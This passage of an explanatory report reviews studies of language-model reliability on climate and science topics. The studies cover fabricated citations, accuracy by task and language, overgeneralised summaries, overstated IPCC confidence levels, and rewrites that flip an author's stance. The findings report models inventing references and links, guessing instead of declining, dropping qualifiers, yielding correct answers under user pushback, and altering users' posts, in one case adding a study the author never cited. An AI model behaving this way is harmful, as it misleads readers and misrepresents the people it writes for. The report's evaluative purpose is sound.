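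The 10% to 25% is a rate of bad addresses, and a real paper with a mistyped address would probably count as made up. The share of references that don't support the sentences citing them could be considerably higher. The automated checker could not access up to half of the sources, often because of paywalls.

Models did worse with images. Most left them out when they were optional, but when Huebscher and colleagues made an image compulsory, between 50% and 80% of the image links were false. Models seem to make things up when a prompt requires something they can't supply from memory, so demanding five references or a chart from a model without search risks getting invented ones.

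Good references don't guarantee a good answer. Bulian and colleagues had people check whether Wikipedia passages supported the key points of GPT-4's answers, and found almost no correlation (0.03) between this support and the answers' accuracy ratings. Some fully supported answers scored very low on completeness, because checking sources doesn't show what an answer leaves out.

Answers that people edited from drafts for CLINB averaged 4.8 references, while the model's own answers averaged 9.2. Someone who publishes generated text can also trim its references by opening every link and deleting any reference that doesn't support its sentence. CLINB didn't test models with search. A model that can search doesn't need to recall addresses from memory, but it can still misread the page it finds.

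### From textbook facts to combined policies

A larger, more recent study does give error rates. UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, and University College London (UCL) presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* on November 16, 2026, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the researchers tested up to 33 models. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they used nine climate and environmental datasets, including two they had developed themselves.

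| Task | Models | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer textbook-style questions | The best | 88–96% |
| Decide whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim | The strongest | 71–77% |
| Decide whether two policies together achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects | Average | 33.8% |

The result for textbook questions agrees with CLINB's finding that leading models know the subject well. Heath (2026) adds in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that climate scientists judged the models' open-ended explanations comparable to PhD-level work. But at 88% to 96% accuracy, models still get between one in 25 and one in eight answers wrong, which is a lot for someone who publishes hundreds of texts without reading them. These figures come from neutral questions, and accuracy fell sharply when users disputed correct answers.

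The drop in the last row partly reflects how the results are reported. The top two rows show the strongest systems and the last shows an average, so the best model may have scored somewhat higher than 33.8% on combined policies. But with three possible answers, guessing gives 33.3%. A single model guessing on all 656 policy questions in the study would typically score within about two percentage points of that, so the half-point difference is not evidence of skill.

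Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that the models did relatively well on the effects of individual policies. They could describe what a carbon tax does, but not how its effect changes when it is combined with a second policy. Suppose a carbon tax alone would cut emissions by 10 units and a wind power subsidy alone by 8, both largely by closing coal plants. If they would close many of the same plants, the two together might cut 14 units instead of 18, so the correct answer is "less" than the sum of their separate effects. Other pairs reinforce each other. For example, subsidies for electric cars cut more emissions if another policy has already cleaned up the power supply.

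The study took its correct answers from En-ROADS, a simulator of how policies and technologies affect energy, emissions and warming. Those answers depend on its assumptions about prices, technology and behaviour, and another simulator might give different answers for some pairs. That could explain some of the models' errors, but it probably wouldn't explain a score at the level of guessing unless En-ROADS itself were no better than chance.

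### Why accuracy falls as tasks need more reasoning

The simplest reason models do better on textbook questions is that they can often recall the answers instead of constructing them. Many documents contain a question such as "Which gas contributes most to human-caused warming?" close to its answer, so training makes "carbon dioxide" a highly probable continuation. Few documents explain how a particular carbon tax interacts with a particular subsidy, so a model has to construct that answer.

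To judge whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, a model has to work out what the claim asserts, what was measured, and whether the evidence is relevant to the claim. A passage about Antarctic sea ice may share many words with a claim about the Antarctic ice sheet, but sea ice is frozen seawater and the ice sheet lies on land. A model that relies on similar wording will classify the passage as supporting or refuting the claim when it does neither.

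Errors also accumulate over several steps. If a task has *k* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole task right with probability *q*^*k*. If *q* is 90%, the model correctly answers 90% of one-step questions and 73% of three-step questions. These figures are close to the reported scores, but nobody has counted the steps in these tasks, and a wrong step sometimes leads to the right answer by luck.

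To work out the effect of combining two policies, a model has to estimate roughly how large each effect is and how much they overlap, and keep those estimates consistent. Models that write out intermediate reasoning can do some of this, and those with access to a simulator could run it. Perez-Ortiz, the senior UCL author, told Kitson that people should be careful when they move from asking AI what we know about climate change to asking what to do about it.

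A model therefore helps most with a claim list when the claims are settled facts that many documents repeat. If a text has to say that a new study strengthens or weakens a finding, a person should make that judgement and add it to the list. A claim that two policies together will achieve some total cut needs a source that calculated their combined effect. Adding up the separate effects is an easy mistake to make, and the total looks reasonable.

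### Accuracy by language

The UNESCO and UCL researchers also tested five of the models in 13 languages. Global Issues reports these averages:

| Language | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| Hindi and Bengali | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| Urdu | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| Swahili | 78.3% | 21.7% |

Spanish, French and Portuguese had results similar to English. Accuracy was ten points lower in Swahili than in English, which nearly doubled the number of wrong answers. A publisher who finds the error rate tolerable in an English batch therefore can't assume it will be tolerable in a Swahili batch from the same model and prompt.

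The likely cause is the amount and quality of training text in each language. Kitson reports that models don't necessarily reason through a question in one language and translate the answer, so a fact a model gives correctly in English may be missing or weaker in Swahili. Many speakers of the lower-scoring languages live in South Asia and East Africa, where people are especially exposed to climate change. Those regions also need more local information, which models handle badly in any language.

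### Local temperatures and the pattern of warming

Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested models' knowledge of local climate by asking for the average July air temperature between 1991 and 2020 at 15,395 points on land, spaced one degree of latitude and longitude apart. They gave the models the coordinates and usually the nearest town, region and country, but no search or other tools. The correct values came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

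The researchers reported the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight. GPT-5 had the lowest, 3.5 °C, and most models had errors between 3 and 6 °C. The models' answers reflected that the tropics are warm and mountains cool, and were on average only about 1 °C too high or too low. But an error of 3.5 °C is more than three times the 1.09 °C by which the world had warmed by 2011–2020, so a model's recall of a local temperature is far too rough to show whether a place has warmed.

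Errors were much larger at high altitude. GPT-5's error was 1.9 °C below 500 metres, where 60% of the points lie, and more than 11 °C above 2,500 metres. At high altitude, nearly all the wrong answers were much too warm. One possible reason is that the nearest named town to a mountain point usually lies in a valley, so the model may have given a reasonable temperature for the town rather than for the colder slopes around it.

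Place names still helped overall. When Kuznetsov and colleagues gave models only coordinates, the error rose by an average of 27%, and for GPT-5-mini from 3.7 to 5.6 °C. Training text describes the climate of named cities far more often than the climate at a pair of coordinates. Specialised training didn't help. ClimateGPT, which its developers had trained further on climate texts, had the largest error of all, at 10.2 °C.

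The researchers then asked the models how much July temperatures had changed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C of warming across all the points, close to the 1.05 °C in ERA5, but they had almost no correlation with the real pattern from place to place. A smaller model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave about 0.8 °C nearly everywhere. Documents often give the global figure but seldom the trend at a particular point, so a model asked about one town appears to give a variation on the global number.

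This kind of error is hard to spot in a finished text. "July temperatures in the district have risen by about 0.9 °C since the 1960s" reads like a local finding, and nobody who knows the global average will think it odd, but the true figure might be half or twice as large. Local trends in a claim list should therefore come from a weather service or a dataset, and a checker should be suspicious of any local number without such a source.

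Kuznetsov and colleagues also asked each question ten times and averaged the answers, which cancels some of the random variation and makes the models look slightly more accurate. A user who asks once will see errors at least as large on average. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recall more, but a model can only recall local trends that somebody has written down.

### Test questions and real requests

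An accuracy score is useful only if the test resembles the work the model will do. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares about 6,000 climate questions that people had asked language models with about 3,100 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark generated from textbooks. A language model labelled each question by topic, intent and expected form of answer, and people checked a sample of the labels.

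ClimaQA concentrates on the physics of the atmosphere, a topic whose share of questions was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among real requests. Users asked much more about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covers. About 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or a piece of writing. The benchmark's answers were mostly a short statement, a value or a choice from a list, while users wanted paragraphs, longer explanations and lists. These differences in purpose and form remained when the researchers compared only questions about atmospheric science.

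These results for ClimaQA don't apply to every climate benchmark. CLINB, for instance, uses real questions and asks for full written answers, and the UNESCO and UCL study covers policy. But the mismatch limits what a high score on textbook questions shows. Someone who asks for a 600-word article on heat pumps wants the model to choose which facts matter, state them with the right certainty and treat a disputed policy fairly. A model can answer 95% of multiple-choice questions about the atmosphere correctly and still do this badly.

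Liu and colleagues also found that people ask models much the same things they ask other people on Reddit, and that the mix of topics in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment is close to what people want to know. This suggests a simple way to build a better test. A publisher can take 50 requests of the kind they expect to make, use IPCC chapters to list what each answer must contain, and count the errors in the model's drafts. The error rate will be rough, but it will apply to the publisher's own work.

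### Accuracy and readiness to guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. A wrong guess and an "I don't know" affect accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, in the same way, so a test that reports only accuracy can't distinguish them. The difference matters to readers because a wrong guess looks like every other sentence.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately on a general-knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, it calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2026 it reported a share of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In October 2026 it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4%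 for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

A model with accuracy *a* and guessing rate *g* gives false answers to a fraction (1 − *a*) × *g* of all questions. The table applies the highest and lowest of those guessing rates to two hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions.

| | Model with 80% accuracy, guessing rate 59% | Model with 70% accuracy, guessing rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
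| Right answers | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 1 |
| Questions declined | 8 | 29 |
| Share of given answers that are right | 87% | 99% |

In the unrounded figures, the more accurate model gives about ten times as many false answers as the other. Which model is better depends on how it will be used. A student who will check everything may prefer the model with 80 right answers to the one with 70. A publisher who can't check every sentence is better off with the second model, because each refusal marks a claim that someone has to look up.

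Some climate tests don't let a model decline to answer. Kuznetsov and colleagues asked for only a number, and repeated the question up to three times if the reply wasn't a valid one. The errors they measured therefore include guesses that a model might have declined to make in an ordinary conversation. CLINB similarly required references, so a model without search had to produce an address or break the instructions. Artificial Analysis's rates come from short factual questions on many subjects, and a model may guess more or less often in a long text about climate. In an essay, a model usually declines by leaving out a detail, and a reader can't see the omission.

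### Whether climate is a typical subject

Several of these weaknesses also appear outside climate. Huebscher and colleagues note that OpenAI o3's rate of false addresses is consistent with other research on citation errors in language models. Bulian and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation of four AI search engines in which readers thought highly of the answers, but sources fully supported only about half of them. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite studies of other kinds of knowledge in which recall also got worse for rare or detailed facts.

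Climate may still be an easier subject than most for basic facts. The IPCC publishes a summary of the research every few years, and governments, schools and newspapers repeat its main findings in many languages. Health agencies' guidance plays a similar role for vaccines, so models should answer well when asked whether the measles vaccine causes autism. They are likely to do worse when asked how often a rare side effect occurs in one country, for the same reason that they give poor local temperatures. On subjects without a regular assessment, such as the long-term effects of a new food additive, the text that models learn from agrees less. These expectations are based on how training works, and a climate score of 90% doesn't show how accurately a model answers questions about vaccines.

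## How summaries and estimates overstate what the science shows

A summary can mislead even if every number in it is right. Researchers limit their claims to the people they studied, the period they measured and the alternative they tested. A summary that drops one of these limits, or a word such as "may", makes a broader or firmer claim than the study did. A checker who only compares figures will miss this overgeneralisation, which is a form of frame drift.

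*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The trial's abstract concluded that the drug, given weekly at one of two doses, "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this as saying that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease. The summary omits the doses, the comparison with placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds "safe", which the conclusion didn't mention.

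Summaries of climate research can also leave out the limits of a finding. In one experiment, disinformation weakened participants' belief in climate change. ChatGPT-4 summarized this as showing that such disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change". That may be true of people in general, but the experiment measured only its participants.

### What 4,900 summaries showed

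Peters and Chin-Yee gave ten models 200 abstracts to summarise, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Some of the models also summarised 100 full articles on clinical studies. Together, the models produced 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles.

Two researchers then marked every text, original or summary, as "generalised" or "restricted". A text counted as generalised if its results included at least one of these:

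- a generic, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or a percentage, for example "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, such as "the treatment is effective" where a restricted text would have "was effective"
- a recommendation, such as advice to offer a therapy, where a restricted text would only describe how patients fared.

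A third researcher, who didn't know where each summary came from, marked 100 of the texts and agreed closely with the other two. The table gives the share of generalised texts for the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which were themselves generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts on some models and only a simple request on others.

| Model | Simple prompt | "Step by step" prompt | Accuracy prompt |
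|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

In the study's best-known result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the shares in the table minus the 20% for the originals, so they measure a net increase. With the simple prompt, for example, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 restricted abstracts and narrowed three generalised ones, for a net increase of 45 in 100.

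Six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the originals. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised texts as the original authors, and a difference of that size can easily fail to reach significance in a test on 100 abstracts. Newer models generally did worse than older ones. LLaMA's rate rose from 51% to 89% between versions, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo.

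Nearly all of the older models' increase in generalised claims came from the medical abstracts. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 were already generalised, so summaries had little room to broaden them. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo raised the number to 91 and GPT-3.5 Turbo left it at 88. The newer models summarised only medical texts. The study is therefore weak evidence about summaries of climate papers, many of which appear in journals like *Nature*. If an abstract overstates its result, a summary that repeats the overstatement counts as faithful under this method.

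### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians. It had covered all 100 full articles. The experts' summaries didn't generalise significantly more than the articles, but the models' summaries did. The odds ratio for the models relative to the experts was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

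The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 4.85 means that the models' odds of generalising were 4.85 times the experts' odds. How much more often the models generalised depends on how often the experts did, as these hypothetical cases show:

| Experts' summaries that generalise | Models' summaries that generalise | Ratio of the two shares |
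|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 62% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 |

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* therefore overstates the difference with the phrase "nearly five times as likely", unless generalised summaries are rare. Larger odds ratios overstate the difference more when read this way. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) reports that the likelihood of generalisation in LLaMA 3.3's summaries rose to 39 times the original level. That figure is also an odds ratio, since a share of 20% can't rise 39-fold. In the table above, LLaMA 3.3's share with the simple prompt is about four and a half times the originals'.

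The odds ratio of 4.85 also averages over very different models. The study's regression coefficients give an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 for DeepSeek, both relative to the experts. The ratio reflects only whether a summary contains a generalised claim, so a summary with one present-tense verb counts the same as one that recommends a treatment to everybody.

### The accuracy prompt that backfired

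The simple prompt asked a model to "provide a summary of the main findings". A second prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". That phrase had improved accuracy on other tasks in an earlier study, but it made no significant difference here. The accuracy prompt told the model to "stay faithful to the source material" and "not introduce any inaccuracies", as Times Higher Education quotes it.

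The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90). The confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.26, so the average effect could be anything from a slight increase to a tripling. The prompt backfired on most of the models tested with it but may have helped one. The share of summaries with generalised conclusions rose from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek and fell from 31% to 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

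Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare the effect to "ironic rebound" in people, who tend to think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they warn against treating models as though they had human minds. The prompt also doesn't mention tense, samples or scope, so a model can follow it exactly and still write "the drug reduces blood sugar", which contains no obvious inaccuracy. This would explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it did harm.

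Models may overgeneralise for at least three reasons, none of which the experiment tested. Scientists often overgeneralise too, so models learn from text that already contains the habit. Training on human preferences may reward confident, widely applicable answers over carefully qualified ones. Further training may also damage skills a model had already learned, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, so part of the problem lies in settings that most chatbot users can't see or change.

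Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, later tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the study as the text to summarise, and the overgeneralisations did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this test anecdotal, and one article is far too few to show that the problem has gone away. The result is still a good reason not to apply the 2025 percentages to current models, or to assume that asking for accuracy still backfires.

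### Whether broader wording misleads readers

Grawitch mainly objects that the study measures wording rather than exaggeration. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write, and their authors often claim much more in the discussion sections. Readers expect a summary to interpret a little. If the method counts every step beyond the abstract's wording as an error, it can't distinguish a reasonable inference from a distortion.

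The study's own examples partly support this objection. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated with" but kept the population and the comparison, so few readers would be misled. Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk". This turns an association into a cause, and a reader might act on it. The study counts both summaries as overgeneralised, so the rates above include an unknown mixture of harmless and serious changes.

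Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, but they argue that when someone asks only for a summary, it should keep the original's scope. That is a fair standard for a summary of one study. In an explainer based on many studies, the present tense may be right. For example, "Warming makes the rain from hurricanes heavier" is a generic claim, and the IPCC has high confidence in it.

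They also acknowledge that most of the texts were medical, and that three prompts are a small sample of the ways people ask for summaries. They note that *NEJM Journal Watch* is a high standard for comparison, because experts write it for other experts. University press officers, who have reasons to make research sound important, might overgeneralise as often as the models do.

Broader wording matters less if readers discount it, and a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), tested whether they do. In the study, 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees read one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely it applied and how credible it was. The researchers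 put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

Generics seemed to all groups to apply more widely than the other versions. Psychologists interpreted the conclusions more narrowly than laypeople by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers by 0.48. Both models' interpretations were broader than laypeople's, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. The gap in credibility ratings was larger, with ChatGPT-5 rating the conclusions about one point higher than laypeople did. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may expect readers to supply the usual conditions, but readers often won't, and a model asked to check the sentence may not flag a problem.

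Human participants and language models also chose the best wording for a typical finding. Of the humans, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the bare generic, which states the finding without a qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the humans'. These results are consistent with models' tendency to drop qualifiers when summarising, though a model's rating doesn't reveal a belief.

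The follow-up also weakens the case for Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation to make models report results in the past tense. Readers found past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than generics, so writers need not lose trust by wording results carefully. But laypeople still applied past-tense conclusions much more widely than specialists did. Stating who was studied and for how long probably helps more than changing the tense.

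### Choosing the IPCC's confidence level

Summaries can also overstate certainty. This is easier to measure in climate science because the IPCC attaches a confidence level to many of its findings. The ClimateX dataset contains 8,094 sentences from the Sixth Assessment, each labeled with its confidence level. Testers hide the label and ask a model to choose among low, medium, high and very high.

*LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) ran this test on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5-preview), with and without worked examples in the prompt. The best score was 51.33%. The comparisons in this table come from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), which used the same dataset.

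| Who or what chose the level | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Three college-educated people without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| Best of the four OpenAI models | 51.33% |
| A small model trained on ClimateX | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

The best OpenAI model was wrong on nearly half the sentences. It got about twice as many right as guessing would, which is roughly a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

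The task is harder than it looks because a sentence alone seldom shows how much evidence supports it. "Tropical cyclones have become more frequent in this region" reads the same whether it rests on three studies or thirty. The model has to remember the IPCC's judgement or infer it from its other knowledge. A writer who copies the level from the report avoids this problem. Search raised the score to 89.3%, probably in part because the IPCC's reports are online and include the levels, so a model can look them up instead of judging the evidence.

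*Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) tested whether models can judge evidence they are given. Lu took 612 conclusions from the Sixth Assessment, along with the passages that led up to them, and asked models to rate the confidence in each as low, medium or high. DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 66% of the time, OpenAI's o3-mini 65% and GPT-4o 58%. Those scores are well above the 33% expected from random guessing, but about 55% of the conclusions had high confidence, so a program that always answered "high" would score about 55%.

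Accuracy alone therefore overstates how well the models do here. Macro-F1, which gives the three levels equal weight, better distinguishes them from the program that always answers "high". DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.65, GPT-4o 0.57 and the program 0.24. When Lu withheld the evidence and named only the section of the report, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 41% and the other two scored 57% and 58%. The evidence helped, but even with it the best model misjudged a third of the conclusions.

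Models tested on ClimateX tended to overstate the IPCC's confidence in its statements. Lacombe and colleagues scored the confidence levels from 0 for low to 3 for very high, and averaged the difference between each model's choice and the IPCC's. GPT-4o was 0.28 too high on average, Llama 3 70B 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.07, while two small models showed almost no bias in either direction. Most models overrated the low- and medium-confidence statements in particular. Some of that is inevitable because a wrong answer about a low-confidence statement can only be too high, so the averages across all four levels are better evidence of overconfidence.

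As Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, its accuracy stopped improving and then fell, while its overconfidence grew. In Lu's test, however, the models built for reasoning beat GPT-4o, possibly because they had evidence to reason about, while Gemini had only the sentence.

### Estimates of climate impacts

Tamang (2025), in *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, reports a similar tendency. OpenAI's GPT models rated their confidence in statements about the impacts of climate change from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report, and generally gave higher ratings than the IPCC had. The gap widened when the prompt asked them to answer as a climate scientist.

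The models rated how sure they were of statements that the IPCC had already written. They didn't estimate the size of any impact. Tamang describes their overconfidence as overestimating the impacts of climate change, but a model could be too sure that crop yields will fall in a region without exaggerating how far they will fall. Tamang gives only the direction of the difference, so we can't tell whether the models were typically off by a fraction of a confidence level or by two levels.

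*CLIMATE IN THE MACHINE*, Tamang's doctoral thesis, compares the models that overestimated with a baseline model that did not. The overestimating models' answers used a narrower range of concepts and focused more on risk. This is a correlation within one family of models, but it suggests that the overestimation comes partly from how a particular model represents the subject. Writers often begin a prompt with "You are a climate scientist", but in this test that opening pushed the ratings further from those of actual climate scientists.

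### Whether the errors run in one direction

Most of these errors make claims broader and more certain. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed two. If models dropped and added limits at random, the two numbers would be much closer, as they were for Claude 2, which broadened 10 of 200 abstracts and narrowed 13.

Models also tend to be overconfident in their own answers, again with exceptions. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Haiku were overconfident every time they predicted how well they would do on a task. Claude Sonnet was underconfident in both studies that included it. People were overconfident in two of the three studies that asked for predictions. Softening every model's output will therefore sometimes weaken a sentence that was already too cautious.

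Human summaries of climate science also lean toward more severe claims. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* compares about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the IPCC's technical summaries, its summaries for policymakers and ten major US and UK news outlets. Claims became more severe between the technical and policymakers' summaries, and again between the policymakers' summaries and the press. They stayed within the IPCC's accepted ranges, and became more severe mainly because writers chose the higher-impact figures within a range, and less because they dropped uncertainty. A language model scored the claims, so how it rates severity could affect the result. But if human-written summaries do lean this way, a model that learns from them could pick up the same emphasis without making a factual error.

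Overgeneralisation can also make a problem sound less serious, so a checker who looks only for alarmism would miss some errors. One trial in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats, which turns one trial's result into general reassurance. A climate text could do the same with the finding that major hurricane landfalls in the United States show no significant trend since 1900. "Hurricanes are not getting worse" drops the country, the type of storm and the difference between finding no trend and showing that none exists.

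## How drafting and rewriting change a text's position

When a model drafts or rewrites an argument, the text can come out stronger or weaker than the author wanted. In a stance flip, an extreme form of frame drift, the text argues the opposite side from the one the author intended. Stance flips do the most harm when the text appears under somebody's name.

### Posts that changed sides

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine models short human-written texts on 13 contested topics. Eight models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the ninth was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

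In the improvement task, the models rewrote Twitter posts on six topics, including whether to acknowledge climate change. The prompts were requests for an improved, more engaging or more polished version. In the drafting task, the models turned one-sentence arguments from the internet into posts on eight topics, including nuclear energy. In both tasks, the system prompt included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

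The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with five classifiers. Each classifier converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, then checks whether the text is closer to the average of the human posts in favour or of those against. The final score is a weighted average of the five results. A rewrite counts as a flip if it moves the score across 0.5. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that flipped in the improvement task.

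| Model | Climate, against to in favour | Climate, in favour to against | Abortion, against to in favour | Abortion, in favour to against | Atheism, against to in favour | Atheism, in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 14.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.5 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
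| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.7 | 4.1 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 17.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 50.1 | 3.5 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.7 | 3.9 | 17.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.7 | 6.4 | 16.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 19.3 |

All nine models flipped sceptical climate posts far more often than posts that acknowledged climate change. The lowest rate was gpt-5.6-luna's, at about one sceptical post in seven, while Ministral-3-8B flipped half. They also moved posts towards supporting abortion, though less often. On atheism, however, eight of the nine mostly flipped posts towards religion.

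A model's stated opinion is a poor predictor of these shifts. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked the models for a statement about atheism, the models answered favourably, but their rewrites tended to move texts against it. Across all topics, the correlation between a model's stated opinion and the direction of its edits was only moderate (0.41).

The drafting results also cover nuclear energy, a question closer to climate policy. When gpt-5.6-luna drafted posts about it, 10.8% of the arguments against nuclear energy came out in favour, and 1.6% of the arguments in favour came out against. For Ministral-3-8B, the figures were 29.0% and 1.4%.

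The main analysis excluded rewrites that reversed a post's position, because a user would probably notice and reject them. Rewrites that stayed on the same side also shifted the position. In the improvement task, Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. In one post, a woman joked that wanting a better world apparently "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B changed this to "unapologetically beautiful", and the score for feminism rose from 0.70 to 0.97. The rewrite stays on the same side but loses the self-mocking tone, and someone in a hurry might post it anyway.

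### The post about melting ice

One sceptical post read "@UN ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING. #climatechangehoax". The post was sarcastic, since ice normally cracks in summer, and the hashtag confirms this. Ministral-3-8B's version began "@UN new research shows Arctic ice thinning even in summer" and ended with the hashtag #ClimateAction. The score rose from 0.21 to 0.97.

The model kept the topic and the word "alarming" but treated the sarcasm as sincere and replaced the hashtag that contradicted this reading. It also added research and the Arctic, neither of which the original mentioned, and changed cracking ice to thinning ice. Arctic ice is thinning, but the rewrite makes the author appear to cite a new study that they never mentioned and that may not exist.

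Sarcasm may explain some of the imbalance between the two directions. If sceptics more often make their point by mocking alarm, a model that takes their words literally will make more of their posts sound alarmed. Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't test this.

### How much could be classifier error

Tsirtsis and colleagues used only human posts that the classifiers had scored correctly, so a post left unchanged by the rewriting could not count as a flip. A false flip can occur only if the new wording misleads the classifiers.

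Together, the classifiers labelled 92% of the 361 human climate posts correctly. The reported accuracy and F1 score are consistent with 26 of the posts being sceptical and all 29 errors being posts acknowledging climate change that the classifiers labelled sceptical. Errors of that kind would hide flips towards acknowledgement, not create them. But 92% probably overstates the classifiers' accuracy on new text, because they compared each post with an average that included it.

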